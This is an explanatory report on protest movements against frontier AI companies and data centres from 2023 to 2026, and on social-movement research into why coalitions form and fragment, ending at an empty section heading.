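# Grassroots opposition to frontier AI companies: how its coalitions form, why they fragment, and what makes such coalitions last

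## Who opposes the frontier AI companies, and what do they want?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division. Protests against these companies began on a small scale in 2023 and multiplied during 2026. The protesters include people who live near planned data centres (warehouse-sized buildings full of computers that run AI models), children's book illustrators, nurses, leaders of the conservative Tea Party revolt of 2009, and people who believe that AI could kill everyone. No single organisation speaks for them, and many would reject each other's policies.

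In the study of protest, a grievance is a harm or worry that people blame on someone and want put right. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026), an article in the left-wing paper Socialist Worker, describes, for example, a farmer and local councillor in north Devon who fears that a data centre planned by the company XLinks will take scarce water after a hard drought. XLinks says its closed-loop cooling will not drain local supplies. Many grievances about AI are more diffuse, meaning that many people each bear a small or uncertain part of the harm, such as a slightly higher electricity bill.

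A movement organisation is a named group with its own members, money and leaders that works for a movement's goals. One example is PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. A coalition forms when separate organisations act together while keeping their own identities and aims. An event coalition commits its members to nothing after the event. PauseAI and the British group Pull the Plug formed one for a march through London in February 2026. An enduring coalition has shared rules, staff or money. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which lists more than 50 member organisations, a chief executive and five lines of work, is an attempt at one. A movement party grows out of a protest movement and keeps some of its methods, as the German Greens did after the anti-nuclear and environmental campaigns of the 1970s.

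### The main streams of opposition

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, divides American AI politics into six factions by their beliefs and funding. The three most relevant here are the AI safety camp, the left-leaning "AI populists" and the right-wing "MAGA populists". Sorting people by complaint instead gives a longer list of groups, which overlap because a nurse, for example, may also be a parent and live near a data centre.

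| Stream | Complaint | Demand | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centre groups | Water, power, noise, land use, secrecy | Stop or change the project; some want a moratorium (a temporary legal halt) | Residents, farmers, councillors |
| Campaigners against loss of control | AI may become too powerful for anyone to stop or correct | A pause, or a ban on superintelligent AI, by international agreement | Students, researchers, technologists |
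| Unions | Job losses; AI imposed by employers | Contract protection and a say in how employers use AI | Nurses, teachers, actors, tech workers |
| Artists | Companies copy their work and sell substitutes for it | Control over the use of their work | Illustrators, writers, musicians |
| Parents | Harm to children | Child-safety rules | Parents' and family groups |
| Left populists | A few rich companies control the technology | Public control; less AI money in politics | Progressive groups, some unions, Democratic donors |
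| Right populists | Elites and Big Tech override communities | Strict vetting of AI; accountable developers | Grassroots conservatives |
| Religious groups | Machines displace human judgement | Keep humans in charge | Christian and interfaith bodies |

The local groups have the most concrete target, and a resident can share their objections without having any view about AI. Thirty-five people from the north Devon campaign took a coach to London for a march on 5 December 2026, and one of them told Socialist Worker that nobody had genuinely consulted the town. At the same rally, a speaker from Nijjor Manush, a campaign group in east London, attacked plans for luxury housing, offices and a data centre on the old Truman Brewery site, in a borough short of homes. In California's Imperial County, opponents object to a project that could draw 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River, according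 to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). The industry responds that it uses less water than other industries.

Campaigners who fear losing control of AI object to the models themselves. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles one of them, Laiba Rehman, who paused an astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester to volunteer for PauseAI and thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. Some employees of the companies voice a similar fear. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who runs alignment stress-testing (attempts to find where a model's good behaviour fails) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Opponents now use such statements as their best campaign material, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* opens with a column of them.

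The groups in this stream want restrictions of differing strength. PauseAI wants to hold back highly capable general-purpose systems until people can safely control them. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition fronted by online video creators who together have more than 300 million subscribers, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Critics of PauseAI dismiss the extinction argument as paranoia that feeds the industry's hype. Matilda da Rui, PauseAI's head of strategy, replies that AI is already used in defence, where a malfunction could do severe damage.

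Complaints about work are older and easier to settle one employer at a time. The Tech Workers Coalition, an international network, recently helped employees of the crowdfunding company Kickstarter win contract terms that protect them from replacement by generative AI, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026), a feature in IIT Madras's magazine. An employer can grant such terms without OpenAI or Anthropic changing anything. Artists' complaints are more directly about the model developers. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report by the AI news outlet Transformer, quotes an author and illustrator at the February march in London who complained that AI was "just scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes British artists moving from mocking AI output on social media to organised campaigns over copyright,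 jobs and creative control. In July 2025, voice actors in Mexico City demonstrated for a law requiring consent, credit and royalties when software copies a voice.

The populists of left and right both blame concentrated power. Gage describes the left-wing faction as objecting to who controls AI, not to the technology itself. Its spending groups include Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI-industry employees and teachers' unions and wants to make the industry's money a political liability. The most visible organisation on the right is HumansFirst. Its co-founder and chair, Amy Kremer, was an early Tea Party leader and helped to organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. She told Axios that Washington politicians were serving "big tech and big AI billionaires" (*Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*). HumansFirst says it wants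 an "America First AI policy", and Kremer led a letter from conservatives asking for strict vetting of AI. But she and some of the group's organisers do not support data centre moratoriums like the one New York has adopted.

So far, parents' and religious groups seem to have signed statements more often than they have led marches. Parents RISE!, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside unions and PauseAI. Other organisers also speak on parents' behalf. At the London march, a host asked the crowd whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their children, and they shouted "no".

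Much of this opposition lies outside the United States. PauseAI started in the Netherlands and has chapters in 15 countries. In Britain, Pull the Plug was founded at the end of 2025 by Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. "We are not against tech, nor are we anti-AI," the group states in its *About Us*. It wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, which are juries of ordinary people advised by experts, and to carry out their decisions. Transformer notes that earlier climate and economic movements also asked for such assemblies but usually made little progress. Pull the Plug promised to hold its own assembly if the government refused, and its *Let People Control AI* advertised a public meeting, straight after the December march, on the results of what it called Britain's first major citizens'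 assembly on AI.

In May 2026 a team led by Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, published the AI Resist List, a worldwide database of communities resisting the large AI companies. One entry is Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which seeks fair treatment and better conditions for the workers who label AI training data. In India, citizens' groups worried about water and power have protested against very large data centres proposed by Amazon in Mumbai and by Google and the Adani group in Visakhapatnam. Marion Meyers, who worked on the list, told Shaastra that the point is not necessarily to refuse AI altogether. In *The data center fight is going global*, Rogers (2026) sees the local fights as a new direction for climate action, though residents who unite against one building may have no interest in the climate movement's wider programme.

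### The street protests, 2023 to 2026

PauseAI's founder, the Utrecht-based engineer Joep Meindertsma, began gathering supporters online in 2023. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that asked for a pause in giant AI experiments and drew more than 30,000 signatures. On 21 October 2023, PauseAI's supporters held protests internationally, and the group called another for 1 November at Bletchley Park, the site of an AI summit, according to a newsletter from Campaign for AI Safety (2023). These protests were small, and a PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 still drew only a few dozen people.

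The London march of 28 February 2026 was several times larger. Demonstrators walked from OpenAI's office through the King's Cross area, past Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, then sat down in small groups to discuss their fears. PauseAI's invitation, *March Against the Machines*, had billed it as the first coalition march of AI activist groups. Attendance peaked at about 300, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including the discussion. PauseAI's press release (2026) gives "more than 300". A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands", which is not credible, because organisers seldom undercount their own crowds. The march drew people beyond the usual followers of AI policy. The protesters Transformer asked about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which filled that week's headlines, had not been following it.

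On 11 July hundreds of people marched in San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, behind a banner reading "Stop the AI Race" (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). On 18 July HumansFirst coordinated 142 protests in 42 states, up from the 13 or so locations it had listed when it announced the day in June. Texas, a Republican stronghold with heavy data centre construction, held 18 of the protests, Georgia 11 and California eight. No national headcount was available, and the local counts that Reuters collected were modest: about a dozen people each in Atlanta and Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in the heat of Imperial County. The day's achievement was its geographical spread, which showed that someone in each of 142 places was willing to organise a protest.

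September's warnings from inside the companies prompted new protests, though not large ones. Campaigners gathered outside Downing Street after Hubinger's statement (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). On 17 September, about two dozen people protested outside Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026).

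On 20 October, the new American group Irreplaceable held a national walkout, which it had announced for 50 cities and college campuses. It demanded a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules first. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described students' preparations in one city. The walkout's 18 partner organisations included National Nurses United, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen, Women's March and Stop the AI Race. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

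On 21 November, PauseAI held what it called its largest rally yet, with around 1,000 people. That figure comes from a single thin report, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). On 5 December, hundreds of people followed giant puppet heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg through London to Downing Street. The Devon coach party travelled to London for this march.

Whether this amounts to steady growth depends on which events one compares. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's first-year review, describes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster. From a base of 300 in February 2026, that rate would give roughly 730 people by late November, so a rally of 1,000 is slightly ahead of schedule. At the same rate, protests would reach a million people at the end of 2032. But a handful of crowd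 counts from events with different organisers and demands cannot support a forecast of that length.

The counts do show that crowds can be small even when public agreement is wide. Only a third of Americans approved of the pace of data centre construction in a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, and *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia who think AI is advancing dangerously fast. Wiblin's explanation is that the issue is not yet extremely important to most of them. That explanation fits the turnout in Tyler better than public indifference does.

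### Building toward 2028

Two American organisations have published plans for turning this agreement into pressure at the 2028 presidential election. They were partners in the October walkout, but their plans differ.

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions. *Our Plan* calls for the group to spend 2026 recruiting people who are already angry about electricity bills, layoffs or AI's effects on their children. In 2027 it plans to bring workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders together with labour, consumer, child-safety and climate organisations to write a shared federal programme. In 2028 it plans to ask every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". It wants a new president and Congress to pass legislation within their first hundred days in 2029, with binding rules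 enacted by 1 January 2030. The group's walkout page cites as a precedent the June 1982 rally in New York's Central Park, where a million people called for a nuclear freeze.

The shared programme comes a year after the first national protest, so the 18 partners of October 2026 had backed a day of action and a slogan before anyone had negotiated what a federal law should contain, and they still have the hardest bargaining to do.

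Humans in Control starts from the danger of losing control of AI, but it also talks about jobs, scams, data centres and child safety. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate organisation 350.org, took over as executive director in August. In its announcement, Humans in Control (2026) describes a cross-party organisation built on a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. It concentrates on the states likely to vote early in the 2028 primaries, where candidates are still working out their positions and volunteers can question them in person. Its near-term aim, which is narrower than Irreplaceable's, is for whoever wins in 2028 to take meaningful executive action on AI safeguards in early 2029. Its long-term aim is a verifiable international agreement that nobody may develop superintelligent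 AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

Both timetables suit a union or a consumer group, which can treat 2029 as an ordinary time frame for legislation, but they are harder to reconcile with the beliefs of the most frightened campaigners. A law passed in 2029 would offer little comfort to someone who thinks, as Rehman does, that extinction could come within two years. The founder of Humans in Control seems to feel this tension too, and the group says it also supports efforts to win safeguards under the current administration. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, writes that the window for slowing AI is probably short, that grassroots groups are badly underfunded, and that new money would help most within weeks. Gates has an obvious interest in saying so, and the groups themselves wrote most of the summaries in that survey.

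For Humans in Control, the decisive question is whether volunteers stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that can run without close direction from staff. Money would not settle that question, and the group said in its announcement that it was too early to tell.

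## How do widely shared complaints become organised opposition?

A complaint that millions of people share often produces no organisation at all. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and an invented example illustrates his argument. Suppose a change in electricity pricing costs ten million households $10 a month each, and one company collects the resulting $1.2 billion a year. A $12 million campaign would have an even chance of winning back a year's charges, and every dollar adds equally to that chance. A household that gives $12 pays for a millionth of the campaign and raises the chance of victory by one in two million. That increase is worth $600 to all the households together, but only six thousandths of a cent to the household that gave the money.

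The household also gets its refund if other people pay for the campaign. Someone who benefits from a shared effort without contributing is a free rider, and if every household decides to be one, there is no campaign. The company faces an expected loss of $600 million from the same campaign, so it can sensibly spend many times more than the households.

Olson thought that large groups could organise, but only through compulsion, such as a rule that everyone in a factory must join the union, or a selective incentive, meaning a benefit that only contributors receive, such as cheap insurance. Small groups organise more easily because each member gets a larger share of the gain. Sometimes one member has so much at stake that paying for everything is worthwhile.

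The political scientist James Q. Wilson later applied similar reasoning to policies, classifying them by whether people expect the costs and benefits to fall on a few or on many.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: both sides organise and fight | Entrepreneurial politics: the losers organise, and the winners need someone to act for them |
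| Costs fall on many | Client politics: the winners organise and meet little resistance | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, so parties and general opinion matter more |

A state tax exemption for data centres is client politics, because each taxpayer loses very little. A strict law on frontier AI would be entrepreneurial politics, because the burden would fall on a handful of companies while the protection, if it worked, would go to everyone. Wilson's term "entrepreneurial" refers to people like Ralph Nader, who campaigned against dangerous cars in the 1960s and did work that no individual driver had much reason to do. Building a data centre beside a village is interest-group politics, because the neighbours have a lot to lose and the developer has a lot to gain.

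### What gets people past the free-rider problem

Taken literally, Olson's argument predicts fewer protest groups than exist. One reason is that some people get an emotional reward from acting on a cause they believe in, whether or not their own contribution changes the result, as Williams and Payne (1985) noted in *Emergence of interest groups on hazardous waste siting*, a review of research on groups that form against waste dumps. But somebody still has to call the first meeting, and existing organisations make that much easier. National environmental groups gave local opponents of waste sites a structure to copy, tactics, technical information and people to telephone for advice.

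Churches can do the same job for AI. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, already had an audience and a place to gather it when he heard that an AI companion had nearly destroyed a marriage. He hosted a discussion at his church with the head of an AI education non-profit, and has since spoken at other churches, according to the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

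Outside money and staff can also help turn shared complaints into organised opposition. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, argued that sociologists had focused too much on why people were discontented and too little on the practical problems of running a movement. They were willing to assume that any society contains enough discontent to support one. On this view, what varied was the supply of money, time and skilled organisers, some of which could come from sympathisers with no personal stake.

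Much of the organising about AI in general fits their account. Donors connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes AI risk seriously, have helped fund PauseAI, and HumansFirst grew out of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit with past ties to the same movement. In Boise, Idaho, the musician Jack Gardner and his wife Cathryn, an elementary school band teacher, started a local PauseAI group. It was one of 30 active groups by 2026, up from five in 2025. The Boise group had ten volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition. Those numbers are respectable for a new group, but they also suggest how hard it is to organise people around a diffuse worry.

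Money seems to matter less when the danger is local. In *Resource Mobilization in the Case of Emergent Citizen Groups in Disaster*, Neal (1983) examined 17 local groups that private citizens in six American regions had formed over hazards such as floods, toxic waste and pollution. The project drew on more than 140 interviews. Only four groups had received grants directly. Foundations and churches mostly funded larger regional organisations, which passed on advice, pamphlets and contacts. The local groups relied on members' spare time, free photocopying and borrowed rooms. Women led 11 of the 17, and retired people also contributed a lot. The richer groups generally achieved more, but Neal suspected that much of their advantage came from knowing the right politicians.

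### A sudden harm: Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and roughly 150,000 people left the area. In *Resource Mobilization and Citizen Protest in Communities around Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Edward Walsh used the aftermath to examine the resource argument, through fieldwork and interviews with members of nearby protest groups. Anti-nuclear activists had worked in the area before the accident but had attracted little local support. Afterwards, people with no history of protest came to meetings, and new groups formed.

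Residents' grievance had changed in those few weeks, but they had no more money or free time than before. Walsh called this a suddenly imposed grievance and concluded that researchers should treat discontent as variable rather than constant. Neal's disaster study supported this conclusion. Walsh still thought organisation mattered, because groups formed more easily where a case for protest already existed, and the national anti-nuclear movement supplied one.

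Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) later studied four of the protest groups through a survey, fieldwork and the groups' newsletters, and found two paths into protest. In two of the communities, people were less likely to join through established social networks than in the other two. A shock can therefore draw in some people whom friends or organisations would normally recruit.

Even so, most people did not take part. In 1983 Walsh and Rex Warland reported that free riding was widespread around the plant, as Olson would have expected, though his explanation for it fitted less well. All of this research concerns one extreme event, and Walsh had no similar region without an accident to compare it with. The research supports the claim that a sudden local harm can start a movement where activists and arguments are already present, but it does not show whether a milder harm would do the same.

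### From a worry about AI to a planning hearing

A data centre is a much milder harm than a meltdown, but its opponents have a better chance to organise because the planning system gives them advance notice. Residents who learn of a proposed data centre often have an official to complain to, a deadline for doing so and a public meeting where they can find other opponents, while someone with a general worry about AI has no obvious official and no deadline. Latitude Media's *In Indiana, an anatomy of data center opposition* describes a Facebook group against a 500-megawatt project in Lake County, Indiana, that gathered more than a thousand members, who swapped recordings of data centre noise and asked where to get lawn signs.

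Local decisions also change Olson's calculation of whether taking part is worthwhile, because a few votes can settle them. In 2024 a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, passed by three votes to two, so opponents needed only one more official on their side to stop it. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from a project that tracks this opposition, gives examples of more successful campaigns. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for backing a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it the next month. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported an Amazon proposal.

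Officials cannot easily prevent organised opposition by refusing to consult residents. Williams and Payne wrote that, for waste sites, public consultation helps opposition groups grow, but refusing it damages the sponsor's credibility.

Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, began their campaign after the consultation stage. According to the Miami Herald, they did not know what a data centre was until they discovered that one had won approval 300 yards from their home. They learned that it would use more than 4 million gallons of water a day, and Bart Snyder feared for the local aquifers and the backyard pond where he fishes. He sued to halt the project and paid for a campaign to unseat the three county officials who had supported it. The Snyders, who call themselves "hard-core Republicans" and support Donald Trump, also made friends with data centre opponents who had different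 politics. "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces," Bart Snyder said.

The Snyders are close to Olson's special case of a member with enough at stake to pay alone. If the lawsuit succeeds, their neighbours will keep their water too, whether or not they contributed. But few residents could finance a lawsuit and an election campaign. Elsewhere in Indiana, an existing organisation did more of the work.

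Wendy Reigel, a former schoolteacher in Chesterton, heard from a neighbour in 2024 about plans for a huge data centre next to Reigel's home. The developer, Provident Realty Advisors, withdrew its $1.3 billion proposal that June. Reigel carried on, and within a year belonged to a movement that had helped to stall projects across north-west Indiana, according to InkFreeNews' *Data Center Wave Stalls As Indiana Communities Push Back* (2025). The movement worked partly through the Izaak Walton League, a conservation organisation that anglers founded in 1922. As Reigel, Hansen and Brown recount in *PCC Data Center Resolution*, the league's Porter County chapter adopted their resolution on data centres in September 2024, followed by the state division in December and the national convention the next July. By October 2026 more than half of Indiana's counties restricted data centres in some way,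 from limits on location to outright bans, according to Cassel's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026).

### How large is the data centre opposition?

Opposition groups have many potential recruits. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 per cent of Americans opposed a local AI data centre in March 2026. Forty-eight per cent were strongly opposed, and only 7 per cent were strongly in favour. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant, a figure that has never exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup first asked in 2001. Majorities in every party group opposed data centres, though strong opposition was more common among Democrats (56 per cent) than Republicans (39 per cent).

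The exact level of opposition depends on the survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) puts it at 49 per cent in a survey that also ended in March, and at 61 per cent by the summer. Nearly all of Gallup's respondents took a side, so the two March figures may differ simply because Annenberg made it easier not to. But answering a pollster takes little effort, and Olson's problem begins when someone asks the same people to give up an evening.

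Counts of groups and projects come closer to measuring action. In its first report, which covered the two years to March 2025, Data Center Watch found at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. The number reached 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the latest count, for the second quarter of 2026, as 843 groups in every state except Hawaii. The total more than doubled in one quarter and then rose by ten in the next. This could mean that most places with a project to oppose now have a group, or that the researchers caught up on groups they had previously missed, since the first report examined only 28 states.

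The definition of a group is also broad. It includes informal campaigns run through Facebook and petitions, chapters of national bodies such as the Sierra Club, and organisations that oppose a related power plant or transmission line. The 843 groups will therefore range from a few neighbours to organisations with lawyers on staff.

Opponents blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. It counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition, and as delayed if its timetable has slipped while the developer still seeks approval. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) called this a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike, but the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter. Those 45 still amounted to more than half of the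 large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that quarter.

The dollar figures need more caution than the project counts. A single $14 billion project in Arizona made up most of the $18 billion that Data Center Watch's first report listed as blocked. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby three months later. Residents had moved the investment but probably hadn't stopped it. Data Center Watch also warns in the report that blaming delays on opposition alone oversimplifies, because projects also stall over grid connections, incentives and market conditions. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells its detailed findings, so it has some commercial interest in the subject looking important.

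A narrower count supports the same conclusion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports the firm Relae's finding that community pushback stopped 16 American projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments refused seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. These cancellations are a serious obstacle for the industry even if every delay in the other database would have happened anyway.

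### Are the residents against the building or the AI companies?

One could object that these groups do not belong in the AI opposition because they would fight a warehouse or a chicken farm in much the same way. Their stated reasons mostly support this objection. When Gallup asked opponents of data centres in April 2026 to explain their views in their own words, half mentioned the centres' heavy use of resources and 16 per cent mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as utility bills. Worries about AI itself came up mainly in the remaining answers.

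The campaigns' demands are similar. The petition *Demand a Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers in Indiana* bases its case on land, water and the electricity grid. Protesters outside a lunch for the state's governor wanted slower expansion and an end to tax incentives, according to Fox Chicago's *Indiana protesters demand pause on Data Centers*. Often the opponent at the hearing is not an AI company. In Peculiar, Missouri, a residents' group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar fought the property developer Diode Ventures over noise, appearance and house prices.

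Annenberg's surveys give stronger evidence that something other than anger at AI turned people against data centres. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was already 68 per cent and did not change. If anger at AI were driving the opposition, both figures should have risen.

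But opposition to data centres extends well beyond the people who live near them. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which just 8 per cent of opponents lived near one. This doesn't prove hostility to AI, since a data centre can affect electricity bills across a region. Some councils now impose moratoriums on data centres before receiving any proposal. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists Independence County in Arkansas, which imposed one until 2031 because of its limited water supply, and Harpersville in Alabama, which imposed one for six months after developers approached neighbouring towns. Opposing data centres in general, rather than a single project, is a step towards a broader movement, but it still falls short of opposing the companies behind them.

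Some campaigns have taken that further step. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups challenged the pollution from xAI's facility and the lack of public oversight, so their campaign targeted both a building and a frontier AI company. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the present fight to that campaign. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) reports that nearly 200 activists from both parties met in Virginia to discuss data centres that they blamed on corporate greed. Activists in Virginia have been organising for an unusually long time. The state's Data Center Reform Coalition dates from 2023 and coordinated 41 organisations by 2025.

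Older fights over where to put hazardous sites have widened in this way. In 1978 the residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside a buried chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, organised to get their families out, not to change national waste policy. Their leader, Lois Gibbs, founded the Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste in 1981 to help other towns organise, and activists in that network replaced "not in my backyard" with "not in anybody's backyard". In 1982 Black residents and civil rights leaders in Warren County, North Carolina, tried to stop a landfill for soil contaminated with PCBs, which are toxic chemicals. The landfill opened anyway, but the protest became a founding event of the environmental justice movement, and Mahoney places today's data centre campaigns in that tradition.

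People remember these fights, but many others ended when the threat did. Williams and Payne expected groups with a specific aim to grow slowly and hold together until they achieved it or the source of the conflict disappeared. Around American nuclear plants between 1960 and 1995, protest tended to rise after a company cancelled a proposed reactor, because activists pressed their advantage. When a company decided to finish a reactor, the defeated activists tended to move on to other causes. A victory can therefore be a good time to recruit if someone has the next campaign ready. Reigel and the other two members put their resolution to the Porter County chapter about three months after Provident left Chesterton.

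## What brings groups with different aims together?

Bart Snyder risked very little when he offered to join forces with anyone who opposed data centres. A nurses' union that joins a campaign against superintelligence risks more: staff time, the patience of members who pay dues for other things, and some control over what the public thinks the union is for. Organisations take such risks fairly often, and since the 1980s sociologists have studied the circumstances in which they do.

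*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews the research and identifies five conditions that make a coalition more likely: social ties between the groups, suitable internal organisation, compatible beliefs, political threats or opportunities, and enough resources. Usually two or more of them work together.

Personal ties can do a lot to bring groups with different aims together. Before the Iraq war, a range of American organisations formed the coalition Win Without War. Past collaborations and the contacts of five activists explained which ones joined. A cause can suffer badly without bridge builders, people with ties to several movements. When day care workers went on strike in Berlin, the city's feminist organisations did not help them. The organisations were busy with other issues, and nobody inside them had links to the strikers and could argue that the strike was a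 feminist cause too.

A group's internal organisation affects how readily it joins a coalition, because coalition work consists largely of meetings. Groups with professional leaders and a division of labour can send someone to attend. This is harder for groups whose members make every decision together, probably because their delegates can commit to little without consulting everyone else. Groups that already work on several issues also join coalitions more readily than single-issue groups.

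Organisations often look for partners who have what they lack. In Los Angeles, Korean immigrants brought money to a coalition with African Americans, who brought organising skill and contacts. But a group that is short of time and money tends to put its own needs first, so coalitions form more often when resources are plentiful. A threat can increase those resources, as the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg noticed among American abortion-rights organisations. Donors give more when a movement might soon win or lose something, and groups cooperate more easily when they are not competing for the same donations.

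### Is a common threat enough?

In *Crossing Movement Boundaries* (2003), Nella Van Dyke used records of 2,644 left-wing protests on American college campuses between 1930 and 1990 to test whether threats lead groups to protest in coalition. She separated coalitions within one movement (two peace groups, say) from coalitions across movements (a peace group and a civil rights group). Local threats tended to produce coalitions within a movement. Coalitions across movements were more likely when a larger threat, such as a hostile president, affected several kinds of people at once. They were also more likely where there was a multi-issue organisation such as Students for a Democratic Society, the main radical student group of the 1960s.

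Students on one campus can hardly avoid meeting each other, so Van Dyke's results are probably better evidence of what moves neighbours to cooperate than of what brings strangers together. The suffragists and the temperance movement are a harder case. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), which campaigned against alcohol, dates from 1874 and became the largest women's organisation in the United States, according to the Library of Congress (2023). In the 1890s, counting its junior branch, it had nearly twenty times as many members as the National American Woman Suffrage Association. The two causes also had personal ties, since the suffrage leader Susan B. Anthony gave her first public address on temperance in 1849.

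Holly McCammon and Karen Campbell's *Allies on the Road to Victory* (2002) compared the American states over time and found that a political threat to the suffragists' cause and a change in the suffragists' argument helped bring the suffrage and temperance movements together. Size and acquaintance were not enough by themselves. The two movements had conflicting ideas about the proper roles of men and women, and they did not work together at first. As Van Dyke and Amos recount, cooperation began once the suffragists started to emphasise how women differed from men and what women's special knowledge could bring to politics. Temperance women could make this case for the vote without giving up their other beliefs.

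The alliance brought the suffragists many supporters, but most of those supporters could not vote either. A historian of the movement argues in Good Authority, a political science publication, that the suffragists needed partners whose members could already vote, such as farmers' organisations, labour unions, and the Populist and Progressive parties. The national suffrage association won its first victory in Colorado in 1893 and learned its basic lessons about coalitions there. On this account, the most useful ally is one that legislators fear, which may not be the one with the most members or the most similar beliefs.

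McCammon and Van Dyke compared a large set of case studies in 2010 and found that a threat could turn existing ties between groups into a coalition, but not when the groups' beliefs were far apart. The commonly cited exception was the alliance of feminists and religious conservatives against pornography in the 1980s. Whittier's *Rethinking Coalitions* examined congressional hearings, Supreme Court briefs and activists' papers from the period and concluded that this had never been a coalition. Conservatives objected that pornography showed sex outside marriage and incited lust, while feminists objected to what it did to women. The two sides had no overlapping networks, planned no joint protests and openly opposed each other's wider programmes. They met mainly because their shared goal brought them to the same hearings, and they mostly kept quiet about the little they did together.

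Whittier calls such movements collaborative adversaries and thinks their relationship is inherently unstable. Each side's supporters may punish it for working with an opponent, and once the issue is settled or fades, the two tend to go back to simply opposing each other. To become real partners, the participants would have to change their beliefs, leave their parent movements, or both.

However, there is good evidence that having different reasons can help a coalition. The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu studied the American campaign for pure food in the late nineteenth century, in which the Farmers' Alliance, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the National Consumers' League took a range of political actions together. The farmers blamed Eastern big business, the temperance women thought impure food led to diseased appetites and so to drink, and the consumers' league said women must protect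 the household. Haydu found that these different reasons helped the coalition grow, because each group could recruit people whom the others' arguments would not have persuaded.

Van Dyke and Amos reconcile these findings by looking at how closely the partners work together. Groups can sign the same letter almost regardless of what they think of each other, but meeting every week, agreeing on tactics and writing joint statements give them many more chances to quarrel. Members of a formal Dutch anti-war coalition quarrelled so badly over strategy and framing that it struggled to mobilise. A review for the Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) similarly advises that "coalitions of convenience" suit quick mobilisation better than long-term work.

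### How one slogan can hold unlike demands

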